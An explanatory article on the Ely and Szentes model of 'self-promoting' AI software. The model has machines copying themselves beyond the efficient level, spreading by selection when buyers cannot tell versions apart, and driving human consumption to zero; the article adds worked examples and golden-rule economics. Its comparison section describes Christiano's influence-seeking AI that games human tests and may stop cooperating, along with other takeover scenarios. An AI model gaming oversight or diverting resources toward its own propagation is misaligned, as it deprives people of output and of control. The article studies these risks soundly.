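# Self-Promoting AI and Runaway Resource Misallocation

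## What the claim says and what it does not say

In economics, self-promoting AI is AI software that puts more of an economy's output into copies of itself than is best for people. If such software spreads, it may lead to runaway resource misallocation, in which more and more hardware and electricity go into making AI and people have less and less to consume. Misallocation means any use of resources that gives people less to consume than those resources could provide. The idea in this form comes from a working paper by the economists Jeffrey Ely of Northwestern University and Balazs Szentes of the University of Hong Kong.

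The claim is that when one AI system builds or trains another, the new system can inherit the old one's way of dividing resources, including any small error in it. Some errors lead to fewer copies and some to more. Versions that make more copies become more common, and the extra copies use up resources that are then unavailable for making things people want. This could happen without any person wanting it or any machine wanting anything.

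Ely and Szentes (2024) formalize this reasoning in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. Their model economy runs on machines, each made up of a unit of hardware and the AI software that determines what the machine makes. The software is described by a single number, the self-promotion parameter h, which is how many copies of itself the machine makes before it makes anything for people. An efficient machine has h = 1, so it replaces itself once and turns the rest of its output into goods for people. A machine with h above 1 is called self-promoting, which here refers to copying, not advertising.

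The outcome depends on transparency, which is how well buyers can tell which software a machine runs before they buy it. If buyers can tell perfectly, market prices can keep self-promoting machines from spreading. If their information is even slightly imperfect, the only stable market outcome in the model is one where machines make only machines and humans consume nothing.

A small advantage is enough, because it compounds. In an illustration with numbers that are not from the paper, 999 of 1,000 machines replace themselves exactly once per generation, while one makes 1.05 copies, as do all its descendants. After ten generations that one machine has become 1.6 machines, an increase hardly anyone would notice. After a hundred it has become about 131, or nearly 12 per cent of the total. This assumes that every machine keeps getting the same amount of electricity. In an economy with a fixed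 supply, the machines would begin to run short, but by then the self-promoting version already makes up a large share of them.

### Origin and publication history

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen was unpersuaded by an essay in which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection favours AI over humans. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen noted that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models and asked why nobody had applied one to AI. That October, Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduced the abstract of Ely and Szentes' paper. Cowen welcomed the paper as a model, at last, of some of these claims, whether or not one agreed with the conclusions. He also proposed changes to the model, including costs that rise with scale and a wider choice of contracts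 between people and machines.

The abstract in that post is the same as the one on the version of 25 January 2024 apart from a typing error, so the main result did not change between them. There is at least one later version, dated 10 December 2025, which Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, still lists as a working paper in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). He describes it in half a sentence, as a model of AI as "self-propagating software under natural selection". That fits the earlier text, but it is too short to tell from it whether any of the theorems changed, so a detailed account of them still has to rely on the January 2024 version.

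No journal seems to have published the paper. Balazs Szentes's staff profile at HKU Business School doesn't include it among his selected publications, though a selected list is weak evidence. The theorems have therefore probably not been through full journal refereeing, but their proofs are short, and a reader with some calculus can check the main one.

### Alignment, selection and markets

AI researchers call a system aligned when it does what people want, which leaves open whose wants count. Pinter points to a distinction by Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit between alignment with an operator and alignment with society. The distinction matters because a firm with a self-promoting machine may lose nothing if it can sell the surplus copies at a good price, even though people as a whole end up with fewer goods. Ely and Szentes use a social standard. An aligned machine must make consumption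 goods at the efficient level and, unusually, the machines it produces must also be aligned, so a machine that did its own work perfectly but produced faulty successors would not qualify.

Natural selection enters in the second half of that standard. Selection needs a population whose members differ, offspring that resemble their parents, and variants that leave different numbers of offspring. None of this requires anything to be alive. In the model, every machine uploads its own code onto the machines it makes, so they resemble it. Differences arise from small errors in the code, which later copies inherit. The paper calls these errors mutations, by analogy with biology. It measures success by the growth factor, the average number of working copies that a machine leaves in the next generation. Ely and Szentes offer robots that build robots as the literal case, and the use of AI to train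 AI as a looser one that already exists.

Inheritance also separates this problem from ordinary mistakes by AI. *An Economy of AI Agents* considers AI that shops for people and sometimes buys the wrong things. In a large market, those mistakes need not distort prices if they are independent of one another and average out to zero. Copying errors could also average out to zero, with as many machines drifting below h = 1 as above it, but the problem would remain. Lines that make less than one copy per machine die out while lines that make more than one grow, so the surviving errors are all in the same direction.

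The best reason to doubt that this could go far is the market. A market equilibrium, or Walrasian equilibrium, is a set of prices at which firms maximise profit, consumers buy what suits them best within their budgets, and supply equals demand in every market. The First Welfare Theorem holds that such an equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no rearrangement could make one person better off without making another worse off. Its main conditions are that everyone takes prices as given and that everything people care about has a market. It does not require good intentions. Ely and Szentes stress that it covers "even wildly mis-aligned and self-interested agents", since a firm that wastes resources pays for the waste.

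By that logic, a self-promoting machine should sell at a discount and firms should give it little electricity, but this is possible only if they can recognise it. When buyers cannot tell machines apart, all machines trade at one price and the theorem fails. The efficient equilibrium still exists, but Ely and Szentes find another in which all the electricity goes into making machines.

An equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if no small group of mutated machines can outgrow the existing ones. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) describes the same idea as a population's resistance to rare invasions by mutants. An economy of only efficient machines is in equilibrium even when transparency is poor, because prices balance and no firm could earn more by acting differently. But if a few machines with h slightly above 1 are introduced, they multiply faster than the rest. The claim is therefore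 that the market cannot stay at the efficient outcome, even if it reaches it.

### Limits of the claim

There is no AI takeover in the model. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can unplug it, and Ely and Szentes regard this as the best case for humans. People also own the firms. In the summary by Sylvain Chassang, an economist at Princeton, humans stay in charge and alignment fails because the production of final goods collapses. Machines and people do not compete for survival either, and Ely and Szentes contrast their model with Hendrycks on this point.

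The theorems also give no dates or probabilities. Ely and Szentes prove that slightly self-promoting machines can invade the efficient equilibrium, and that no mutated machine can outgrow the population in the equilibrium with zero consumption. They do not trace the path from the first equilibrium to the second. An economy might take a very long time to make that transition, or spend much of that time in states that are only somewhat wasteful. They use "catastrophic" to describe the stable equilibrium, and the proof gives no reason to expect the economy to reach it soon.

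The mechanism is not unique to AI either. Chassang finds it not fundamentally different from the way empire building inside companies already selects for business practices that do little for human welfare. AI might differ in that software can copy itself, including its flaws, more exactly and with less human involvement than a company can copy its culture. This is an assumption about technology built into the model.

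### Four neighbouring scenarios

Readers can easily confuse this claim with four other accounts of AI risk that also end with resources going to the wrong place: the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's influence-seeking patterns, the AI researcher Andrew Critch's production web, and gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025.

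| Scenario | Who or what misdirects resources | Does any AI intend it? | Is selection necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-promoting machines (Ely and Szentes) | Many ordinary machines, each slightly off | No | Yes, among inherited versions of software |
| Paperclip maximiser (Bostrom) | One extremely capable AI | Yes, as a means to its goal | No |
| Influence-seeking patterns (Christiano) | AI systems that seek influence | Yes | Yes, in a loose sense |
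| Production web (Critch) | Automated firms that supply one another | No AI need plan the harm | Competition among firms, without copying errors |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Institutions that no longer depend on people | Not necessarily | Competitive pressure to replace people |

Bostrom's thought experiment resembles the model mainly in its end state. In Ely and Szentes' summary, people set an AI system to optimise the production of paperclips, and it takes over all the world's productive resources to make nothing else. The model's end state is nearly the same, with machines in place of paperclips, but the causes are very different. Bostrom's scenario requires a system with a goal, the ability to plan for it, and enough power to override everyone who objects. The software in Ely and Szentes' machines makes h copies and then switches to consumption goods, and it would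 not pass for intelligent. Giving Bostrom's system a better goal might prevent the paperclip outcome, but in the model the original system was already fine and the trouble began with a copying error.

Christiano's account, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes at length in Overcoming Bias' *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, is closer in mechanism. It describes a process that is effectively selection. Patterns that expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies, tend to gain influence and so can come to dominate large systems, unless competition or deliberate effort holds them down. But Christiano's influence-seekers are strategic. They game whatever test people apply to them, and may at some point stop cooperating all at once. A self-promoting machine gets past buyers without any strategy, because it differs so little from an efficient machine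 that their information cannot separate the two. Christiano lists competition as a possible check, but even full competition does not suffice in Ely and Szentes' economy.

Hanson's objection to Christiano might seem to refute the claim about self-promoting machines as well. Economists have studied for decades how agents exploit the people who hire them, and Hanson sees nothing in that literature to suggest that smarter agents do more harm. Models of the problem usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find limited losses. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child does worse as the advisers available become more capable. The objection has some force against a story about clever AI, but less against self-promoting machines, because their effect does not depend on cleverness and the loss from any one machine can be arbitrarily small. The literature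 Hanson cites is mostly about a principal and an agent. It is less useful for understanding agents that manufacture their own successors, and the damage in the model comes from that succession.

In the production web, a scenario Critch described in 2021, companies hand their management over to AI because those that do so work faster. The automated companies come to trade mostly with one another, in materials, construction and manufacturing. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. Each company may do its own job competently, and the harm comes from their combined effect. Better transparency would not obviously prevent this, because the companies might still have strong commercial reasons to carry on even if everybody knew exactly what each company's software does. In Ely and Szentes' model, by contrast, perfect transparency is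 what allows prices to work.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and citizens. As AI takes over those roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no AI seizes power. Ely and Szentes' model economy has no workers to begin with, and consumers already receive all the income because they own the electricity and all the firms. In the equilibrium with zero consumption, this ownership does them no good, because electricity and machines both have a price of zero and there are no consumer goods to buy. Giving everyone a share in the AI companies might therefore address part of the worry about disempowerment, but it would do nothing about self-promoting machines.

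### Heavy investment in AI by people

Large spending on data centres and chips is not in itself an instance of the claim. When a company builds more AI capacity, people make the decision, wisely or not, and they can reverse it. They may be investing in the ordinary sense, giving up consumption now to have more later. If they are wrong, they lose money, which gives them a reason to stop.

People can systematically overinvest even without self-promoting software. Pinter treats this as a separate mechanism. In his model, firm owners choose how much AI capacity to install, and the AI agents that run it divert some of it to tasks the owners do not want. Each owner ignores how the owners' combined investment affects wages and the risk of a loss that hits every firm, so in a one-sector economy they can install too much. In his two-sector example, they install too little in one sector. The agents'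 objectives stay fixed, and no version of the software spreads faster than another.

The remedies differ accordingly. In Pinter's one-sector economy, a small coordinated cut in capacity makes people better off, under the conditions he sets out. Cutting the number of machines would not stop self-promotion, because the faster-copying version would still copy faster. Investment would begin to count as evidence for Ely and Szentes' claim if AI systems helped decide how much AI to build, later systems inherited the tendency to decide that way, and systems with more of that tendency became more common as a result. The size of the spending is not evidence of any of this, because even an economy run entirely for people's benefit has to spend part of its output on replacing worn-out machines.

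## How much machine-building is efficient and how much is too much

Ely and Szentes's model determines exactly how much output should go into replacing machines, and therefore the point at which building more of them starts to leave people with fewer goods.

### Output, electricity and replacement

Ely and Szentes start with an economy in which people still make every decision. It has three goods: hardware, electricity and a consumption good that stands for everything people want to buy. Firms combine H units of hardware with E units of electricity to make F(H,E) units of output. They can turn each unit of output into one unit of the consumption good or one new unit of hardware. Hardware lasts one generation. To have H units of hardware in the next generation, the economy must build H new ones, which leaves F(H,E) − H for people to consume.

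Ely and Szentes fix the supply of electricity at 1 to reflect the limits on natural resources. They also assume constant returns to scale, so doubling both hardware and electricity doubles output. But if only hardware increases, the machines must share the same electricity, and each new one raises total output by less than the one before.

Constant returns make the size of a firm irrelevant, so Ely and Szentes treat each machine as a firm of its own. A machine with e units of electricity makes f(e) = F(1,e) units of output. If H machines share the electricity equally, each receives 1/H and together they make H × f(1/H), which equals F(H,1). A machine's output has an upper limit, however much electricity it gets, and this limit must be above 1. Otherwise a machine could never make enough to replace itself and leave some output for people.

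### The efficient stock and the largest stock

When all the electricity is in use, people consume F(H,1) − H. Each additional machine takes one unit of output to replace, so it raises consumption if it adds more than one unit to output and lowers consumption if it adds less. The stock of machines is therefore efficient when the marginal product of hardware, the extra output from one more machine, equals 1.

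Past that point, output keeps rising, but more slowly than the amount needed to replace machines. Eventually F(H,1) = H, where maintaining the machines takes all of the economy's output and leaves nothing to consume. This is the largest stock of machines the economy can sustain.

Suppose that F(H,E) = 4HE/(H + E), a formula chosen here for illustration and not taken from Ely and Szentes. With E = 1, output is 4H/(H + 1), and its derivative, the marginal product of hardware, is 4/(H + 1)². This equals 1 when H + 1 = 2, so the efficient stock is 1. Output is then 2, of which one unit replaces the machines and people consume the other. At the largest stock, output is just enough to replace the machines, so 4H/(H + 1) = H, which gives H = 3. One unit can stand for a million machines, so a stock of 0.5 can mean 500,000 machines.

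| Machines (H) | Electricity per machine | Output per machine | Total output | Marginal product | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0 |

With a stock of 2, each machine makes 1.33 units, enough to replace itself and leave a third of a unit for people. Every machine therefore looks productive when inspected on its own. But the second unit of machines adds only 0.67 units to total output and takes 1 unit to replace, so people would be better off without it. The loss occurs because adding machines leaves less electricity for each one.

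Misallocation in this economy is the amount by which consumption falls short of 1, the most that the available electricity can provide. It is a third of a unit when H = 2 and a whole unit when H = 3. Too few machines also cause misallocation (a sixth of a unit when H = 0.5), but self-promoting software pushes the economy towards too many. Total output is a poor measure of misallocation because it rises by half as H goes from 1 to 3, while consumption falls to zero.

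Ely and Szentes prove that when people decide what to make, their model economy has only one market equilibrium, and it is efficient. Hardware must cost the same as consumption goods, because firms would otherwise make only whichever sold for more. The price of electricity equals what one more unit adds to a machine's output. In the worked example this is 4/(1 + e)², which is 1 when e = 1. Each firm pays 1 for a machine and 1 for electricity, sells a new machine for 1 and a unit of consumption goods for 1, and makes no profit. People own the electricity, so they receive 1 and spend it on the consumption goods.

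The formula differs from the paper only in that the marginal product of hardware approaches 4 as the stock approaches zero, whereas Ely and Szentes assume it becomes infinitely large. This does not change the efficient stock, the largest stock or the prices.

### Why growth reaches a ceiling

Fixed electricity keeps machines from multiplying without end, even under what Ely and Szentes call "explosive dynamics". If the economy in the worked example starts with a machine stock of 1 and puts all its output into machines, the stock doubles to 2 in the next generation, then grows only to 2.67, 2.91 and 2.98 as it approaches 3. Growth slows because each machine gets less electricity and so makes fewer copies. Any stock above 3 would shrink. For example, 6 units of machines could make only 3.43 units of output.

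Early growth can still be very fast. If the stock were 0.01, each machine would have plenty of electricity and could make nearly four copies, as could most of its descendants for a few generations. "Explosive" therefore means geometric growth, with the number of machines multiplying by a roughly constant factor each generation until the shortage of electricity slows it.

The ceiling doesn't protect people, because they already have nothing to consume by the time the economy reaches it. It also limits only the total number of machines, so one version of the software can keep spreading at the expense of the others even after that total stops growing.

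More electricity would raise the limit on machine-building without solving the problem. If E were 2 instead of 1, constant returns would double the efficient stock to 2 and the largest stock to 6. People could then consume 2 units at the efficient stock, but would still have nothing to consume at the largest one.

### The golden rule and over-accumulated capital

Economists worked out the same condition for ordinary capital, such as factories and tools, long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1961 Edmund Phelps asked what share of its income a society should save to maximize consumption per person in the long run. According to the scientific background paper for his Nobel Prize (2006), the savings rate should equal the share of national income that goes to capital. Equivalently, the return on capital, after wear and tear, should equal the economy's growth rate. Phelps called this the golden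 rule, after the principle of treating others as one would like to be treated, because every generation saves the same share. Several other economists, including Maurice Allais and Joan Robinson, published the rule at about the same time.

Ely and Szentes' condition is a special case of the golden rule, which requires capital's marginal product, before subtracting wear and tear, to equal the growth rate plus the share of capital that wears out. Their economy doesn't grow and its machines wear out completely in one generation, so the marginal product must be 0 + 1 = 1. The worked economy also satisfies the savings version of the rule, because at the efficient stock machines earn half of all income and half of all output goes into replacing them.

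Phelps later showed that saving above this rate benefits no generation. *Inefficiency and the Golden Rule* (Mitra and Ray, 2012) gives a short proof by cutting the stock of machines by a fixed amount and keeping it lower from then on. If the economy in the worked example has 2 units of machines and replaces only 1, people immediately consume 1.67 instead of 0.67, and every later generation consumes 1 instead of 0.67. From a stock of 3, cutting to 1 unit gives people 2 units at once and 1 in each later generation, instead of nothing. Economists call an economy dynamically inefficient when some generation could consume more without any other consuming less, and the Nobel Prize paper describes the resources in such an economy as "left on the table".

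An economy with too few machines has no such free gain. To move from a stock of 0.5 to a stock of 1, it would have to build 1 unit out of an output of 1.33, so consumption would fall from 0.83 to 0.33 for one generation before rising to 1. Whether that generation should make the sacrifice depends on how one weighs its welfare against that of later generations, whereas an excess of machines is a loss however one weighs them. In growth theory a stock of 0.5 therefore counts as dynamically efficient, although it falls short of what Ely and Szentes call efficient.

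Excess capital is not always wasteful if production has large economies of scale. Mitra and Ray show that Phelps's result fails when consumption falls as the stock grows past the golden rule but rises again before the stock reaches its maximum. This could happen if a second production method became worthwhile only at a large scale. An economy's capital stock could then rise and fall forever, always above the golden-rule level, and the economy could still be efficient. A constant stock above the lowest golden-rule level would still be inefficient. This exception cannot arise in the worked economy, because consumption falls all the way from a stock of 1 to a stock of 3.

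People saving for old age can build up too much capital, as the firm owners in Pinter's model can. Peter Diamond's 1965 paper *National Debt in a Neoclassical Growth Model* studies an economy in which people provide for retirement by lending to entrepreneurs. The capital stock in this economy's competitive equilibrium can be above the golden rule. According to lecture notes from Johns Hopkins University, this happens because each household lives for only two periods, so nobody takes the whole future path of capital into account. A lecture outline from Reed College notes that people who will be unable to work when old may have to save a lot, however little their savings earn. If they could move income into old age another way, such as through social security, they could save less and consume more when young, and later generations would also gain.

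The First Welfare Theorem does not rule out inefficiency in Diamond's model, even though its markets are competitive, because the model's generations go on forever. Over an endless future, an economy can avoid waste at every date and still be inefficient.

### A test for excess capital

The golden rule is hard to apply directly, because nobody observes the marginal product of a whole economy's capital. Interest rates can be compared with growth instead, but the answer depends on which rate is used. *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency* (Abel, Mankiw and colleagues, 1989) cites estimates from company accounts that put the return on US capital at about 10 per cent, far above the growth rate. Treasury bills, which are almost free of risk, earned only 0.3 per cent a year after inflation between 1926 and 1986, well below the growth rate. Only the Treasury bill comparison implies that the US had built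 too much capital.

Abel and colleagues explain why the safe rate is misleading. Owners of capital face the risk that its price will fall, so they may accept a very low return on a safe asset even if capital is highly productive. In their example of an economy that lives off a fruit tree, the safe rate can stay negative forever even though the tree always bears fruit and nobody is wasting anything.

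Their own test compares what capital earns with what the economy invests in it, to determine whether capital is "a spout or a sink". The economy is dynamically efficient if capital always pays out more than it absorbs, by at least some minimum fraction of its value, and inefficient if capital always absorbs more than it pays out, by a similar margin.

The worked economy shows why this makes sense. Suppose that machines and electricity each earn their marginal product. With a stock of 2, machines earn 0.89 but cost 2 to replace, so they absorb 1.11 more than they bring in. People have to cover that difference from the 1.78 they earn by selling electricity, which leaves them 0.67 to consume. With a stock of 0.5, machines again earn 0.89 but cost only 0.5 to replace, so they add 0.39 to consumption. At the efficient stock, the borderline case, machines earn 1 and cost 1 to replace.

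The United States clearly passed the test. Its capital income exceeded investment by more than 8 per cent of national output in every year from 1929 to 1985. The results for Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan from 1960 to 1984 led to the same conclusion. This held even for Japan, which had seemed a likely exception because it invested so much. In 1984 Japan invested 28 per cent of its output, against 18 per cent in the United States, but its capital income was also higher, at 38 per cent of output against 28 per cent.

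Past data cannot establish that the theorem's condition is met, because the pattern must hold in every period and in every possible future. Barbie, Hagedorn and Kaul, in *Assessing Aggregate Tests of Efficiency for Dynamic Economies*, object that the test relies on strong assumptions about the future. Using a different criterion, they also find no excess capital in the United States. Profits may also include monopoly gains or rent from land, which would make capital look more productive than it is. Abel and colleagues judge that neither is large enough to overturn their result.

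The test is also about a whole economy, and it is easy to misuse on a single fast-growing industry. Suppose the worked economy moves from a stock of 0.5 to the efficient stock of 1 in one generation. During that generation, machines earn 0.89 and the new ones cost 1, so spending temporarily exceeds earnings. This shortfall is part of building up to the stock that gives later generations the most to consume. Abel and colleagues make a related point about new firms. If investors regularly put money into them, the total flow from firms to investors can be negative even though every established firm pays dividends. Spending more than it earns therefore doesn't by itself show that an AI industry is wasteful. It would be more worrying if the shortfall continued after growth had stopped, as it does in the worked economy with a constant stock of 2.

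The test would also miss the worst case in Ely and Szentes' model, where consumption is zero. Machines and electricity are then free, so measured profit, investment and the value of capital are all zero, and there are no money flows to compare.

### When growth is the measure of success

An economy in which machines make only machines can be ideal for growth, even though it is disastrous for consumption. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), John von Neumann studies an economy in which goods produce one another and every natural resource, including labour, can expand without limit. Workers consume only necessities, which he counts as an input to production, and all other income is reinvested.

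Von Neumann looked for a state in which everything grows by the same factor in each period. In this state, the economy cannot use more of any good than it makes, and any surplus good is free. No process can earn more than the rate of interest, and firms abandon any that earn less. He proved that such a state always exists. Its growth rate equals the interest rate, and no other way of organising production could sustain faster growth. At these prices, firms therefore choose the methods that make the economy grow fastest.

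The economy in the example would behave like this if every new machine came with its own free unit of electricity. Each machine would make 2 units of output. If both went into building machines, the stock would double every generation and grow from 1 to 1,024 in ten generations. If one unit replaced the machine and the other went to people, the stock would stay at 1, and by von Neumann's measure half the output would be wasted.

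Phelps's golden rule also makes the return on capital equal to growth, but it leaves people far better off. Under the golden rule, the economy reinvests everything that capital earns, and people consume everything that labour earns (in the worked economy, everything that electricity earns). In von Neumann's economy, people get only what they need to keep working. That sacrifice produces growth while resources can keep expanding. But if electricity is fixed at 1, the same policy takes the worked economy to a stock of 3, where growth stops and people still have nothing to consume.

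## How self-promoting machines spread and when prices stop them

So far, people have decided how much of the worked economy's output goes into new machines. Ely and Szentes next let software make that decision. People still decide how much electricity each machine gets, but the software divides the machine's output between copies and consumption goods. The outcome depends on what buyers know. Ely and Szentes consider cases where nobody can observe a machine's software before buying it, where everybody can, and where buyers see noisy signals of the machine's past performance.

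### Copies first, goods second

A machine that gets e units of electricity produces f(e) units of output. It turns this output into copies of itself until it has made h of them, and only the remainder, f(e) − h, becomes consumption goods. If f(e) is smaller than h, the machine makes no consumption goods. Every copy has the same h.

In the worked economy f(e) = 4e/(1 + e), which gives the following results for three machines.

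| Electricity | Output | Efficient machine (h = 1) | Machine with h = 1.1 | Machine with h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1 | 1 copy, no goods | 1 copy, no goods | 1 copy, no goods |
| 1 | 2 | 1 copy, 1 unit of goods | 1.1 copies, 0.9 units of goods | 2 copies, no goods |
| 3 | 3 | 1 copy, 2 units of goods | 1.1 copies, 1.9 units of goods | 2 copies, 1 unit of goods |

Output stays below 4 however much electricity a machine gets, so a machine with h = 4 never makes anything for people.

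A machine makes goods last, so cutting its electricity reduces the goods it makes before it reduces the copies. If the owner of a machine with h = 1.1 cuts its electricity from 1 unit to 0.38, the machine stops making goods but still makes 1.1 copies. To keep it from multiplying, the owner has to cut its electricity to a third of a unit or less. People can always unplug a machine, but they need a reason to unplug that one rather than another.

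Ely and Szentes assume that people cannot rewrite the software, even when they understand it perfectly. They also keep h fixed for simplicity, so a machine does not respond to prices or the amount of electricity it gets. They expect their main results to hold for more complex software, since complexity would only give a machine more ways to invade.

Their stability test starts with a market equilibrium in which every machine leaves exactly one copy, then adds a few mutated machines, too few to affect any price. The equilibrium is unstable if some value of h gives the mutated machines a growth factor above 1 in every generation, and stable if no value of h can give them a growth factor above 1.

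### When buyers cannot tell machines apart

If nobody can observe the software, firms can't tell machines apart, so all machines trade at one price and firms give each the same amount of electricity. Ely and Szentes prove that this economy has only two kinds of market equilibrium. In both, each machine leaves one copy, because the supply of machines must match the demand. In one kind, the software stops after one copy, and in the other, the machine has only enough electricity to make one.

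If the software stops after one copy, the equilibrium is efficient. In the example economy, there is 1 unit of machines, electricity costs 1, and people consume 1. Machines can have any price, because each firm buys one machine and sells one copy at the same price.

In the other equilibrium, the worked economy has 3 units of machines, and each machine gets a third of a unit of electricity and makes one copy of itself and nothing else. Electricity must then be free, because a firm that buys one machine and sells one copy has no money left to pay for it. Machines must also be free, since otherwise a firm could use more of the free electricity to make extra copies and sell them at a profit. And h must be at its maximum, which is 4 here. With any lower h, a firm could use enough free electricity to make h copies and then some goods to sell.

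Free electricity therefore helps no one in this equilibrium, because the machines turn any amount of it into more machines. Unplugging machines would not help either. When people chose what to make, they could cut an excessive stock from 3 to 1 and immediately consume more. If they made the same cut with machines that have h = 4, each remaining machine would get three times as much electricity and make two copies instead of one, but it would still make no goods.

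The efficient equilibrium is unstable. Each machine has enough electricity to make 2 units of output, so a mutated machine with h = 1.1 has a growth factor of 1.1, and one with h = 2 has a growth factor of 2. A mutated machine can invade whenever its h is above 1. In the equilibrium with zero consumption, a machine can make only one unit of output, so no software can leave more than one copy. This is the only stable equilibrium when nobody can observe the software.

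Efficient machines could not restore consumption by invading that equilibrium. They would have a growth factor of exactly 1, the same as the machines around them, so they could survive in small numbers but not spread. They would also make no goods, since each would have only enough electricity to replace itself. Software with h below 1 would do worse. With h = 0.9, for example, the number of machines running it would shrink by a tenth every generation.

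Firms may have no financial reason to resist when self-promoting machines invade the efficient equilibrium. If machines cost 1, the owner of a machine with h = 2 pays 1 for the machine and 1 for electricity, then sells two copies for 2. The owner of an efficient machine also pays 2 and earns 2, from one copy and one unit of goods. The self-promoting machine would lose its owner money if machines cost less than 1 and make a profit if they cost more, but the price would not change how fast it spreads as long as buyers cannot recognise it.

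### The spread in the worked economy

The stability test covers only the start of an invasion, when the mutated machines are too few to affect prices. To illustrate what might happen next, suppose that 0.001 units of machines with h = 2 enter the worked economy alongside 1 unit of efficient machines. Suppose also that firms run every machine and divide the electricity equally among them. This illustration is not a result from the paper.

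| Generation | Efficient machines | Machines with h = 2 | Electricity per machine | Total output | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 2.03 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 2.11 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 2.51 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.34 | 0.43 | 2.80 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 1 | 1.89 | 0.35 | 2.97 | 0.03 |

In generation 10, for example, 1.68 units of machines share the electricity and each machine makes 1.49 units of output. An efficient machine replaces itself and makes 0.49 units of goods. A machine with h = 2 makes 1.49 copies of itself, so generation 11 has 1.01 units of that type, slightly more than it has of the efficient type.

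The efficient machines never decline in number, because each always has enough electricity to make one copy. But they lose the electricity they would have used to make goods. In the long run the economy approaches 1 unit of efficient machines and 2 units of self-promoting ones, each machine with a third of a unit of electricity. A third of the machines still run the right software, but they make no goods for people.

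For several generations, little seems wrong. After five generations, consumption is only 3 per cent lower and total output is rising. After ten generations, consumption has fallen by half, while total output is a quarter higher than at the start.

A smaller error takes longer to have its full effect and is harder to notice. With h = 1.1, the newcomers need about 73 generations to match the efficient machines in number. Consumption is still 0.98 after 50 generations and 0.70 after 70, but it falls to 0.53 by generation 73 and 0.02 by generation 80. Most of the decline happens in the last ten generations or so, and the end point is the same, with 3 units of machines and nothing to consume.

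This path depends on firms running every machine they have. If they could scrap surplus machines for free, they would run fewer and give each one more electricity. In the worked economy, if every machine had the same h (between 1 and 4), people would then have (2 − √h)² units left to consume. That is 0.90 when h = 1.1 and 0.34 when h = 2, so neither error alone would bring consumption to zero. But machines with a higher h could invade each of these populations in turn, because they would get the same electricity and make more copies. Consumption would reach zero only when h reached 4. Ely and Szentes do not work through the case of free scrapping, but they say it leaves their analysis qualitatively the same. In the worked economy, the final outcome is the same, but reaching it would take a series of errors instead of one.

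### When buyers can tell machines apart

If everyone can observe the software, each version has its own market and price. Ely and Szentes prove that a market equilibrium exists in this case and that every equilibrium is efficient. In their example economy, firms use only efficient machines, which cost 1, and electricity also costs 1. Since nobody makes self-promoting machines in equilibrium, their prices need only be low enough that no firm could profit from using them. Many sets of prices meet this condition.

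One of these is a flat price of 1 for every machine. It supports the efficient outcome, but that outcome is not stable. A firm with a machine that has h = 2 would buy 1 unit of electricity, make two copies and sell them for 2, which is what it spent. Because the firm breaks even, it has no reason to use the machine less, even though it knows what the machine is. Self-promoting machines therefore spread as quickly as they would if nobody could observe the software. Being able to observe it protects people only if prices depend on what is observed.

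Ely and Szentes then prove that other prices make the efficient equilibrium stable. In their example, a machine costs 1 if h is 1 or less and nothing if h is above 1. A machine with h = 2 is then free, but its copies also sell for nothing, so its owner can earn money only from goods. With 1 unit of electricity, the machine makes two copies and no goods, so the owner loses the 1 spent on electricity. With 3 units, it makes one unit of goods, but the electricity costs 3. No amount of electricity is worth buying, so the owner switches the machine off, and it leaves no copies.

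The same happens when h = 1.1, although this machine is much closer to an efficient one. With 1 unit of electricity, it makes 0.9 units of goods, so the owner loses 0.1. No other amount of electricity would make a profit. Even if h were 1.001, the owner would lose 0.001 and would do better to leave the machine off. When people can observe the software perfectly, the small loss from a tiny error is enough to stop the machine from spreading at all.

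Machines with h below 1 need no penalty. At a price of 1, a machine with h = 0.5 makes half a copy and 1.5 units of goods from 1 unit of electricity, and its owner breaks even. Firms are willing to run such machines, but the number of machines halves every generation.

Even a machine that is only slightly wrong would not find a buyer at a discounted price above zero, because the discount lowers the value of what the machine makes by more than it lowers the cost of the machine. At a price of 0.9, a firm that buys a machine with h = 1.1 saves 0.1 on the purchase but earns 0.11 less from selling the 1.1 copies, so it loses 0.01 overall. In the worked economy, a buyer would lose money at any price between 0 and 1. At a price of zero, a firm can at least leave the machine idle and lose nothing. This gives some reason to expect that a self-promoting machine would become worthless once people could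 recognise it and someone tried to sell it.

The theorem shows only that prices exist at which the efficient equilibrium is stable, not that a market would reach them. The instability at a flat price of 1 may be less serious than it sounds. If self-promoting machines became numerous, there would not be enough electricity to run all of them at the old prices. The machines' price would probably fall below 1, and firms would then stop using them. The stability test cannot establish whether this would happen, because it holds prices fixed.

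### What the stability test leaves open

Ely and Szentes test only small invasions at given prices, so their theorems do not show how consumption would fall to zero or how fast. Chassang's model, by contrast, has an equation for how each agent type's share changes over time. In that equation, types that expand faster than average become more common.

The speed in years would also depend on how long hardware lasts, since that is the length of a generation. At five years per generation, the machines with h = 2 in the example economy would halve consumption in about 50 years, and those with h = 1.1 would take about 365 years to become as numerous as the efficient machines. These times would change if errors kept occurring. A machine with h = 2 could appear while those with h = 1.1 were still rare, and its descendants would overtake the efficient machines about a dozen generations later.

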